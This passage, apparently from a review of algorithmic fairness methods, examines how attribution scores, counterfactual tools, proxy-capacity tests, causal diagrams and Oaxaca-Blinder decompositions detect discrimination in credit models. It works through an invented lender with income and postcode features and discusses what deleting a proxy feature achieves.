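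The method also changes only one feature at a time, so it finds nothing for people who are far from the cut-off. Goethals and colleagues had this problem with data on law students, where rejected non-white candidates were further from a favourable prediction than rejected white ones. As a result, every feature except the law school admission test score appeared more often in the explanations for white candidates.

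*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares explanations differently. It matches people from different groups who have similar merits and checks whether the reasons for their credit decisions are also similar. Someone first has to decide which features count as merit, which raises the same dispute over what information is legitimate.

ReasonX, a tool built by State and colleagues, lets users attach conditions to a counterfactual question, for instance that age may not fall or that race must stay the same. To look for discrimination, the researchers fixed every feature except one (age, race or sex) and checked whether changing that feature could reverse the prediction. They ran this test on 1,000 people from a census dataset, using a decision tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. In a tree with up to five levels of questions, changing sex alone could reverse 12% of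 the predictions and changing age alone 9.5%, while changing race alone reversed none. In a tree with three levels, changing sex had no effect either, so these figures describe particular trees and not the census data. The researchers treat a reversal as a reason to investigate further, and their test doesn't cover proxies.

ReasonX works only on decision trees, so other models must first be approximated by a simplified copy. State and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a model that combines many trees, by training a single tree to imitate it. In the best copy, changing sex could reverse 4.8% of predictions. But that copy gave a different prediction from the original in 5.2% of cases, so its errors could account for the whole effect. An investigator who can run the original would do better to change the sex in its inputs directly.

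### Baselines and retrained models

Attribution scores are always relative to something. The applicant's +9 and −5 came from a comparison with all applicants, but other comparisons are just as easy to make. Replacing features independently gives:

| Compared with | Average score | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 66 | +9 | −5 |
| Group B | 62 | +10 | −2 |
| Group A | 70 | +8 | −8 |
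| Applicants approved at a cut-off of 80 | 80 | 0 | −10 |

Every row is correct. The last row is the most useful for explaining a rejection at that cut-off, because it compares the applicant with people who got the loan. The second row would make the postcode look like a minor factor, because most people in group B also live in the south. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline with the scores, and how they filled in missing features. Without that information, readers can't tell whether −2 and −10 come from two different models or the same one.

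Correlated features cause a different problem when a firm retrains its model, because the new version may, by chance, rely on different ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such features can at once match the model in question, stay the same after retraining, and give every feature a definite place. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income could each rank as the most important feature about half the time, depending on the random numbers used in training.

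Caraker and colleagues conclude that checking a single model for reliance on a proxy can be no more reliable than flipping a coin. That is true if the aim is to judge a lender's data and training method, since another training run might have produced a model that relied on something else. But a rejected applicant faced one particular model, and if it relied on postcode, it doesn't help the applicant that a retrained version might have relied on income. They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated. Averaging describes what the data support more accurately than scoring one model does, but it is less accurate about any single decision.

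### When methods disagree

People often run several methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All but three said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared less about whether the exact scores matched than about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. One recalled a rejected loan for which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the rejection and another showed it counting against it.

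Some of these disagreements disappear once we know what each method measures. For our applicant, LIME would give postcode a weight of about +10 because a northern postcode raises the score, while the Shapley value is −5 because this applicant lives in the south. Both values are correct. Other disagreements come from different baselines or different ways of filling in missing features. Some are errors, because methods that work from samples can be off by chance, and a straight line may fit a model badly even close to the person in question.

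Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across different kinds of model. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Someone looking for discrimination can usually test the disputed claim instead. If two methods disagree about whether postcode mattered, the investigator can change the postcode and run the model again.

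Another proposal is to train models so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two methods can agree because they share a flaw.

A model can also be built to discriminate without its explanations revealing it. This is one reason Goethals, Martens and Calders, in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, want independent auditors to check the model instead of its owner. It is also why PreCoF tries every feature instead of stopping at the first explanation it finds. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, consider such explanations useful in many cases but argue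 that nobody should rely on them alone to guarantee fairness in high-stakes decisions.

### What the scores can't tell us

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a score near zero doesn't always mean that the model ignores a feature, and that a positive score doesn't always mean that more of the feature would raise the output. Many people interpret scores in these ways. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

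Even in a model with a single feature, an attribution score can fail to show how a small change in that feature would affect the result. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant with an income of 30,000 scores 70. Attribution scores have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so income gets 70 minus the average. If the average is also 70, income gets zero, whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it the same. The average depends on the model's scores for people with very different incomes, which are irrelevant to what would happen near 30,000.

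The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method scores each feature using only that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the real input.

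Now suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model responds to modest changes in a feature. They want a rule that raises the alarm when the model responds (sensitivity) and stays quiet when it doesn't (specificity). The theorem states that, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that has at least a 90% chance of flagging every responsive model will also have at least a 90% chance of flagging some unresponsive model. Ignoring the scores and flagging models at random 90% of the time would work equally well. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, some model has both.

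This result holds only if the feature takes many values, like income or age, and the baseline includes people outside the range under study. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave quite differently near the applicant than elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, including both of the invented lender's, but a Shapley value of zero can mislead there too. Suppose a model gives every man 60 points, women over 50 only 50 points, and younger women 75. Half of the applicants are women, and a fifth of each sex is over 50, so the average score is 65. For a woman over 50, revealing her sex first raises the expected score from 65 to 70, a change of +5. If her age is revealed first, the expected score is 55, and revealing her sex then lowers it from 55 to 50, a change of −5.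 The Shapley value of her sex is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Yet the model uses sex directly, and a paired-input test would show that she would have scored 10 points more as a man.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often the scores mislead in practice, which a worst-case theorem can't show. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They checked whether attribution scores could predict what happened to the output when they varied a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at a single point, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat chance.

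Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and its average among the inputs. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes in any smooth model. The theorem also doesn't rule out testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a group of ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a modest response more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. The model's owner can easily run it that many times, but a rejected applicant with access only to the lender's application form can't.

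## Neutral features that stand in for a protected trait

Attribution scores don't show whether postcode stands in for group membership in the invented lender's model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) turns the distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use into two tests. The first is how well the feature reveals the trait, and the second is whether the model relies on the feature in a way that leaves members of the group worse off. A model can meet one test but not the other. For example, photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a model that receives them needn't base its output on skin colour.

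### How close the link must be

Weerts and colleagues designed the tests for European law. Under that law, direct discrimination does not require bad intent, and an employer or lender can seldom justify it. European courts find direct discrimination when a decision rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex.

Courts haven't settled how closely a neutral criterion must match a protected trait to count as direct discrimination. British judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only some men, those aged 60 to 64, but it was direct discrimination because it disadvantaged no women. The Court of Justice of the European Union has gone somewhat further.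 It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though other people might wear such signs for political reasons.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that the courts look for a deterministic link, as in the case of the man who would have swum for free but for his sex. A link that is only statistical usually falls under indirect discrimination, which a lender may try to justify. The standard is lower for proxy use, since the criterion needs only a significant influence on the outcome. On this reading, a group B applicant would struggle to prove direct discrimination by the invented lender, because a fifth of the people in the south belong to group A.

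Many researchers use "proxy" more loosely. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, collected the definitions in circulation. The lender's postcode satisfies some of them and not others:

| What makes a feature a proxy, or its use proxy discrimination | Does the lender's postcode qualify? |
|---|---|
| It is correlated with the trait | Yes |
| It predicts the trait and the trait predicts it | Largely, since each guess is right 80% of the time |
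| The trait is one of its causes | Only if group membership affects where people live |
| It is useful because it reveals the trait | Yes if loan officers marked down group B, no if a factory closed in the south |
| Someone uses it in order to reach the group | Only if the lender intended this |

If correlation with a protected trait were enough to make a feature a proxy, too many features would count. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, but Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Correlations also depend on the population. A feature could be unrelated to race across the world, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. An auditor could therefore go "proxy fishing", trying different populations and measures until almost any feature looks like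 a proxy.

Tschantz treats "proxy discrimination" as a term for a cluster of concerns rather than choosing a single definition. He thinks the accusation becomes more justified as a feature meets more of the conditions. He doubts that anyone could prohibit proxy discrimination as such without either giving it an artificially narrow definition or banning almost all classification.

### A threshold for proxy capacity

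Weerts and colleagues tested mutual information, a common measure of capacity, on the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. On their scale, 0 means that two features are unrelated and 1 means that they are interchangeable. A person's relationship to the householder scored highest as a proxy for sex, but its score was only 0.271. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 recorded as wives were women. The score was low because it averages over all the categories, and several others, such as "not in family", contain many people of both sexes.

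In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, proposes looking at a feature's most revealing value instead of the average. For a numerical feature, the lender splits the values into ranges and looks at the most revealing range. The test flags the feature if the share of group members there is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence required. This strength, called a Bayes factor, is the number of times more common the value is among group members than among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the odds that someone with that value belongs to the group are B times the overall odds, π / (1 − π).

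Sharma flags a value if it is at least B times as common among members of the group as among others. The share of people with that value who must belong to the group therefore depends on the group's size. With B = 19, the cut-off is 95% if the group makes up half of all applicants and 37% if it makes up 3%. A simpler test would use a 95% cut-off for every group, but it would almost never identify a proxy for a small minority. A 95% share is odds of 19 to 1, and the overall odds for the 3% group are 3 to 97, so the value would have to be 19 × 97/3, or about 614, times as common among members as among others.

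At the invented lender, 80% of group B and 20% of group A have a southern postcode. The postcode is four times as common in group B, so its strength of evidence is 4. Lacking a steady income is only 1.25 times as common in group B. Sharma sets the threshold, B, at 19 in most of his examples and at 3 in one. The lender's postcode counts as a proxy at 3 but not at 19, and the formula doesn't determine which value to use. He suggests choosing B by reference to features that differ between groups but that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. That would make the test consistent, but a lender could also pick a value of B that its own features pass. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

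Sharma tested the method on 10,000 records, using artificial features whose link to a group was known. The group made up 20% of the records, and B was 19, which gives a cut-off of 82.6%. For a feature where the group was concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range, ordinary correlation stayed near zero however strong the link was, while the new measure rose as the link got stronger. Features built to carry exactly the required evidence averaged between 74% and 81%, below the cut-off, and the lowest average was for a value that only 1% of people had. So the test can miss borderline proxies, especially rare ones. When the evidence was about twice as strong, every type of feature exceeded the cut-off.

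On the Adult data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also identified several countries of birth as proxies, including the Philippines, China and Vietnam for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information had ranked birth in the United States above all of these, because being born there is strong evidence that someone is *not* Asian or Pacific Islander.

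The test also flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other" race. Only 20% of the 103 people born there were in that category, but this was far above its overall share of 0.8%. The test measures how much a value raises the probability of a category, so it can flag a value even when that probability remains low. The European court probably wouldn't accept any of these countries as a proxy on its own, since it held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a country of birth doesn't by itself establish an ethnic origin.

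Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates understate the differences between areas. If an estimator gives members of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, an area where 95% of people belong to the group will appear to have 86%. Sharma lowers the cut-off to compensate, but this correction fails if the feature being tested was also used to estimate race, so a lender that infers race from addresses can't test postcodes this way.

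Sharma proposes adjusting features that fail the test instead of deleting them. A second model, trained with the group labels, learns to adjust a feature's value for each applicant using the other features, and the lender uses the adjusted value. In the artificial data, every proxy passed the test after adjustment, and those that were strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy they had added. Sharma doesn't claim that the adjusted features would satisfy anti-discrimination law.

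### Harmless features in combination

The test examines one feature at a time, but features that pass it individually can still reveal a protected trait when combined. If two features are independent within each group, their strengths of evidence multiply. In the invented lender's data, a southern postcode (4) and no steady income (1.25) together have a strength of 5, and 400 of the 480 applicants with both belong to group B. The effect grows with more features. Suppose there are five such independent features, each twice as common in one of two equally large groups. If all we know is that a person has one of them, the probability that they belong to that group is 67%. If they have all five, the strength is 32 and the probability is 97%.

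Some neutral features reveal a protected trait only in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Many years later, attendance at the school and age are each weak predictors of sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. Location data can similarly reveal protected traits if they are precise enough to distinguish the men's toilets from the women's or to show who visits a place of worship.

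Weerts and colleagues suggest measuring how well a whole set of features can stand in for a protected trait by training a second model to predict the trait from them. This model should be the same type as the lender's, so that it can find the same kinds of pattern. But accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the lender's model uses a stand-in, since a large enough set of features can usually predict a protected trait. The investigator still has to find out which combination of features the lender's model uses, and anyone who tries enough combinations will find some that match a trait by chance.

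It is also harder to test whether a model uses a combination of features as a stand-in for a protected trait than to test whether it uses a single one. An investigator can change a postcode and run the model again. But when hundreds of details jointly suggest someone's sex, it's unclear what the same application would look like from a person of the other sex.

### Searching the model for proxy use

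An investigator with access to the model's inner workings can look for the place where it reconstructs the trait. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and go through its components, such as a question in a decision tree, a whole branch, or some of the terms in a sum. They flag a component if it is both associated with the trait and influential on the output. The measure of association is

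association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where X is the component's output and Z is the trait. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X when we know Z. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For influence they use Quantitative Input Influence, here the probability that a random replacement of the component's output changes the decision.

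For the invented lender with a cut-off of 80, the two inputs come out as follows:

| Component | Association with group | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Northern postcode | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Their influence is almost the same, but postcode's association with group is about forty times as strong. With a cut-off of 70, postcode has no influence on decisions, so there is no proxy use, even though its association with group is still 0.16.

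Looking inside the model can also expose discrimination that isn't visible in the results. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours white neighbourhoods but hides this by making offers in Black neighbourhoods to people who are unlikely to accept. In a simple version, half of each race is keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to the keen people in white postcodes and the reluctant people in Black ones. Half of each race receives an offer, so comparing offer rates shows no difference. But one component of the program checks whether a postcode is white, and the result determines who receives offers.

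The search's results depend on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four of a set of requirements that each sound reasonable. One is that a model uses a trait if changing the trait can change its output. Another is that a model doesn't use a trait if all its inputs are independent of the trait. They therefore base their definition on the program's text, so two programs with identical outputs can get different verdicts. An owner could evade the search by rewriting the model, so the method suits cooperative owners.

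Datta and colleagues tried their search on small decision trees. One tree, trained on the Adult data with the sex attribute removed, began with a question about relationship to the householder, which the search flagged. Their repair procedure replaced a different question, about education, with a constant. This brought the influence of the relationship question below the permitted limit but left the question in the tree. In a tree for Japanese consumer credit, the component most worth examining was joblessness, which was weakly associated with sex. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might defend using it as a business necessity. They use the software only to find candidates and leave such judgements to people.

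They also examined the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about firefighters' exams in New Haven. The separate rules for lieutenants and captains had associations with race of 0.051 and 0.060, compared with 0.044 for the whole procedure. They take this as a sign of what was contentious in the case, but there were only 118 candidates and the differences are tiny.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same team, proves that the search finds every individual component that exceeds the chosen limits. In a simulated financial service, the search uncovered more proxy uses than removing features associated with the trait did. The guarantee doesn't cover large numbers of weak proxies scattered across the model, each below the limits but influential together. A large neural network would probably encode a trait this way, and Datta and colleagues say that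 such networks will probably need new techniques.

### Proving reliance in a single decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use formal logic to examine one decision at a time. They explain each decision by finding a set of facts about the person that guarantees it whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. They then add background knowledge about which combinations of facts occur among real people. If everyone who fits the explanation must share a protected trait, the explanation involves a proxy, even if it doesn't mention the trait.

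Their example is Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new loan (a car) and his marital status (single). No single woman in their data wanted a loan for a car, so the last two facts imply that the applicant is a man. No woman in the data could have received a good rating for the same reasons.

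They also prove that whenever the background knowledge makes one feature a proxy, one can build two models that agree about every real person, although only one of them fails a paired-input test. The models differ only on people the background knowledge rules out, such as a single woman who wants a car loan, and a paired-input test can create such a person by changing only Yahya's sex.

That proof is sound, but the background knowledge it relies on can easily be wrong. Single women do buy cars, and one such applicant would make the implication false. The model was also very small, a one-layer network trained on a simplified German credit dataset in which every feature has two values. Sonna and Grastien leave tests on larger datasets to future work. They don't consider Yahya's rating unfair, because a woman with the same age, savings and loan length, but a different marital status, also gets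 a good rating. They assume which women are comparable to him, and the logic can't check that assumption.

### Which correlations are wrongful

None of these methods can show whether the lender's northern bonus came from loan officers who marked down group B or from a factory closure in the south, but the lender's past records might. Tschantz discusses training the model twice, with and without the protected trait, and comparing the weights on the suspected proxy. If the officers marked down group B and ignored postcodes, adding group membership would reduce the northern bonus from 10 points to about zero, whereas the bonus would stay at 10 if the factory closure was responsible.

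This method has its own limitations. Some training procedures spread weight across correlated features, so the bonus might shrink only partly in the first situation. The test would also miss redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race. If the officers had marked down everyone in the south *because* group B lived there, postcode would predict the officers' scores even among people of the same group, and the bonus would stay at 10.

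Researchers describe such differences with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use these diagrams in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) to separate two kinds of feature that a protected trait can affect. A proxy is a feature that we think should not influence the decision. A resolving variable is one whose influence on the decision we accept as legitimate, even though the trait affects the variable.

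In graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for this their rate was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks women were steered away from the less competitive departments might refuse to call it a resolving variable.

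People can also start from different presumptions about which causal paths from the trait to the decision are acceptable. A sceptic objects to every path unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a more benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose group membership affects both income and postcode at the invented lender, and nobody has labelled either as a resolving variable or a proxy. The sceptic objects to the model using either one, while the benevolent observer accepts both. If they agree that income is resolving and postcode is a proxy, they both accept the use of income and object to the use of postcode.

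Kilbertus and colleagues define a model as free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here R is the model's output, and "do" means we set the proxy to a value and let the effects spread to other features. Ignoring the proxy may not be enough to remove its effect on R. Suppose that moving north raises a person's income by 3,000 and that a lender gives 2 points for each additional 1,000. Even if the model doesn't use postcode, moving north adds 6 points. To cancel the effect, the model would have to take postcode as an input and deduct 6 points from northern applicants.

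*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies a stricter standard to individuals. Under this standard, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. A paired-input test changes only the group label.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race also tend to like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 points if they belong to that race. A member with a liking of 5 then has an aggressiveness of 3. If the same driver belonged to another race, their aggressiveness would still be 3, but their liking would drop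 to 3. The insurer can subtract the 2 points and charge the same premium in both cases only if it knows the driver's race, so deleting race from its data would prevent this correction.

Under this standard, the invented lender might not be allowed to use income without adjusting it either, if group membership affects it. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some of a trait's effects, but these again require deciding which effects are legitimate.

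All of this depends on having the right diagram, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone generally can't show which diagram is right. Two diagrams can produce exactly the same records even though the same model discriminates according to one and not the other, so collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help.

Weerts and colleagues summarise critics' deeper objections. Nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, so nobody can directly verify claims about what would have happened had that person's race been different. Some philosophers and social scientists also argue that race and sex are not simple attributes that could be switched while the rest of a person's life stayed the same. If part of what it means to belong to a race is to live in certain neighbourhoods and be treated in certain ways, a diagram with one point for race and an arrow to postcode misrepresents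 race. Kilbertus and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by intervening on a proxy, such as a name, instead of on race, but they still need a diagram to determine what else the name affects.

Defenders of causal diagrams reply that any judgement about fairness relies on causal assumptions, and that a diagram at least opens those assumptions to criticism. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes this case and warns that ideas of fairness that don't match the real causal relationships can lead to undesirable outcomes. Weerts and colleagues add that courts already ask how a claimant would have fared without the protected trait, so lawyers can't avoid counterfactuals by rejecting diagrams.

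The reply justifies drawing a diagram, but it doesn't show that any particular diagram is correct. A lender could draw an arrow from the factory closure to missed payments in the south, and a rejected applicant could draw one from past discrimination to where group B lives. Both arrows may be accurate, and the two sides could agree on every cause but still disagree about whether a lender may penalize people for the economic troubles of a neighbourhood to which discrimination had confined them.

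## Gaps between groups, and what removing a feature achieves

A lender that finds a gap between two groups usually wants to know which features produce it, hoping to close the gap by deleting them. The lender can often identify these features from attribution scores. But deleting them tends to reduce the gap by less than the scores would lead one to expect, because a retrained model can recover much of the lost information from the remaining features.

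### Dividing a gap among features

*Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness* (2020), by SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, describes how to divide a gap between two groups' average scores among the model's features. We compute each feature's attribution for every applicant, average it within each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. An applicant's attributions add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the overall average, so the differences between the groups add up to the gap.

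The invented lender's average score is 66 overall, 70 in group A and 62 in group B. If we replace features independently, the gap divides like this:

| | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in group A | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Average in group B | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Difference | 2 | 6 | 8 |

In a linear model, each feature's contribution to the gap is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. Income contributes 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2 points and postcode contributes 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. The choice of baseline doesn't affect these results, because it shifts both groups' average contributions equally and cancels when we subtract.

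How we fill in missing features matters. If we average over similar applicants and include group as a column, we attribute 3.9 of the 8 points to group membership, although the formula doesn't use it.

Decisions can be divided in the same way, and the result may be quite different. With a cut-off of 80, an applicant needs both a steady income and a northern postcode, and the lender approves 48% of group A and 10% of group B. Before we know either feature, the expected approval rate is 29%. Revealing group A's incomes raises it to 30%, and then revealing their postcodes raises it to 48%. If we reveal postcodes first, the rate rises to 44%, and incomes then raise it to 48%. Postcode therefore adds 18 or 15 percentage points, depending on the order, for an average of 16.5, and income adds an average of 2.5. In group B, the same calculation gives −16.5 for postcode and −2.5 for income.

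| Gap | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2 | 6 | 8 points |
| Approvals at a cut-off of 80 | 5 | 33 | 38 percentage points |
| Approvals at a cut-off of 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 percentage points |

The total gap can also be small because large parts of it cancel. If this lender gave points for some other feature that was more common in group B, the two groups could have equal average scores even though the postcode still lowered group B's average by 6 points. So it makes sense to divide a gap into its parts even when it is close to zero.

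### The economists' version

Economists have divided gaps since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method for studying differences in wages. It fits one regression to each group and splits the difference in average outcomes:

gap = Σ bᴬⱼ (x̄ᴬⱼ − x̄ᴮⱼ) + [(aᴬ − aᴮ) + Σ (bᴬⱼ − bᴮⱼ) x̄ᴮⱼ]

Here x̄ⱼ is a group's average for feature j, bⱼ is the weight of that feature in the group's regression, and a is the starting value. The first sum is the "explained" part, which comes from the groups having different features. The part in square brackets is the "unexplained" part, which comes from the same features having different weights in different groups. Economists often treat the unexplained part as a rough estimate of discrimination, although it also includes the effects of any relevant features missing from the data.

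The invented lender applies one formula to everyone, so both regressions have the same weights and the unexplained part is zero. The explained part is 2 points for income and 6 for postcode, the same as we got by averaging attribution scores. Both results hold for any linear model that never receives group membership. "Explained" can't mean "justified" here, because a model that relied entirely on proxies would also have a fully explained gap.

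The older method is more informative when applied to the human decisions that the model learned from. Suppose the loan officers scored group A as 50 + 20S and group B as 40 + 20S, ignoring postcodes. The gap in their scores is 12 points. Income explains 2 of these, and the mark-down of 10 is unexplained. A lender then trains a linear model on those scores without the group column. The model gives 20.6 points for a steady income and 6.0 for a northern postcode. Its gap is 5.6 points, with 2.1 from income and 3.6 from postcode (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). None of the model's gap is unexplained, because part of the officers' mark-down has become a postcode effect.

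### Deleting the postcode

Postcode accounts for 6 points of the lender's 8-point gap, so deleting it should leave a gap of 2. Suppose the lender deletes it and fits a new linear model to the same target, the original scores.

The new model can use only income. Of the 1,100 applicants with a steady income, 52.7% live in the north, compared with 46.7% of the 900 without one. Applicants with a steady income are therefore about 6 percentage points more likely to get the northern bonus of 10 points, which is worth an extra 0.6 points on average. The weight on income rises from 20 to 20.6 as a result, and the gap after deletion is 20.6 × 0.1, or about 2.1 points, close to the 2 points expected if the weight had stayed at 20.

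Suppose the lender also records which branch an applicant uses, and this matches the postcode for nine applicants in ten, whatever their group or income. The branch added nothing to the original formula, which already used the more accurate postcode. Once the postcode is removed, the branch is the best remaining guide to it. Of the people who use a northern branch, 90% live in the north, compared with 10% of those who use a southern branch. Using a northern branch therefore adds about 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 points. After allowing for the slight overlap with income, the regression gives 20.2 points for a steady income and 8.0 for a northern branch.

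In group A, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% use a northern branch. In group B, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% do. The gap is

20.2 × 0.10 + 8.0 × 0.48 ≈ 5.9

So deleting the feature to which the scores attributed three-quarters of the gap has removed about a quarter of it. New attribution scores would now assign most of the remaining gap to the branch, and the lender could delete that too, and then the next feature with a high score.

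Deleting the branch also makes most scores less accurate. Without it, every score is off by about 5 points, because the model no longer distinguishes between northerners and southerners. With it, nine scores in ten are off by only about 1 point, but the remaining tenth, for people who bank on the other side of town, are off by about 9. Without the branch, everyone with a steady income gets the same score of 75.3, so if the lender still wanted to make 580 loans, as it did with a cut-off of 80, it would have to draw lots among 1,100 people. It would then approve about 32% of group A and 26% of group B.

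The lender could do better by keeping the postcode and giving it less weight. With a northern bonus of 6.5 instead of 10, the gap is 2 + 6.5 × 0.6 = 5.9 points, the same as after deletion. If the lender keeps the overall average where it was, every score is off by 1.75 points, whereas deletion left some off by 9. The average squared error, which linear regression minimizes, is about a third of what it was when the branch replaced the postcode.

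All of this measures error against the original scores. If the officers who gave those scores marked down group B, moving away from the scores may be an improvement, and part of the error added by deleting the feature is not a real loss of accuracy.

### Stopping proxies from taking over

Another feature also takes over the protected trait's effect when a lender deletes the trait itself. This is how the officers' mark-down became a 6-point bonus for the north.

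In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022), Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra proposed a repair for this that aims to remove the trait's influence while leaving the influence of every other feature unchanged. One way to do this is to train the model with the trait included, so that the other features don't have to stand in for it. The model then scores each applicant once as a member of each group and averages the scores, weighted by each group's share of the population.

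The full model of the officers' scores is 50 + 20S for group A and 40 + 20S for group B. Averaging the two gives everybody 45 + 20S. The northern bonus is gone and the gap is 2 points, compared with 5.6 after deleting the group column. If the bonus came from a factory closure instead, the repair would leave it in place and the gap would stay at 8.

A lender that chose between the two methods by accuracy would pick the wrong one. The repaired model differs from the officers' scores by 5 points for everyone, while the model without the group column typically differs by about 4. That model looks more accurate because it reproduces part of the mark-down.

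The repair requires data on applicants' groups during training. Many lenders don't have this data, and a lender might worry that using it is unlawful. The repair also can't help with redlining, where the penalty is on the postcode itself, because it would preserve that penalty.

### A trial with real credit records

The invented lender has two features, or three with the branch. American credit models can have hundreds, so far more features could supply the information lost when one is deleted. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how much explanation tools help with such models. The nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford carried out the study together and first published it in 2022. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures funded it.

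The researchers trained four models to predict default from a credit bureau's records from 2009 to 2017. A logistic regression and a small neural network used relatively few features, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used the full set of several hundred. The records didn't include race, so the team estimated it and sorted people into minority and non-minority groups. About a fifth of the people in the test data were in the minority group, and 22% of them defaulted, compared with 13% of the non-minority group.

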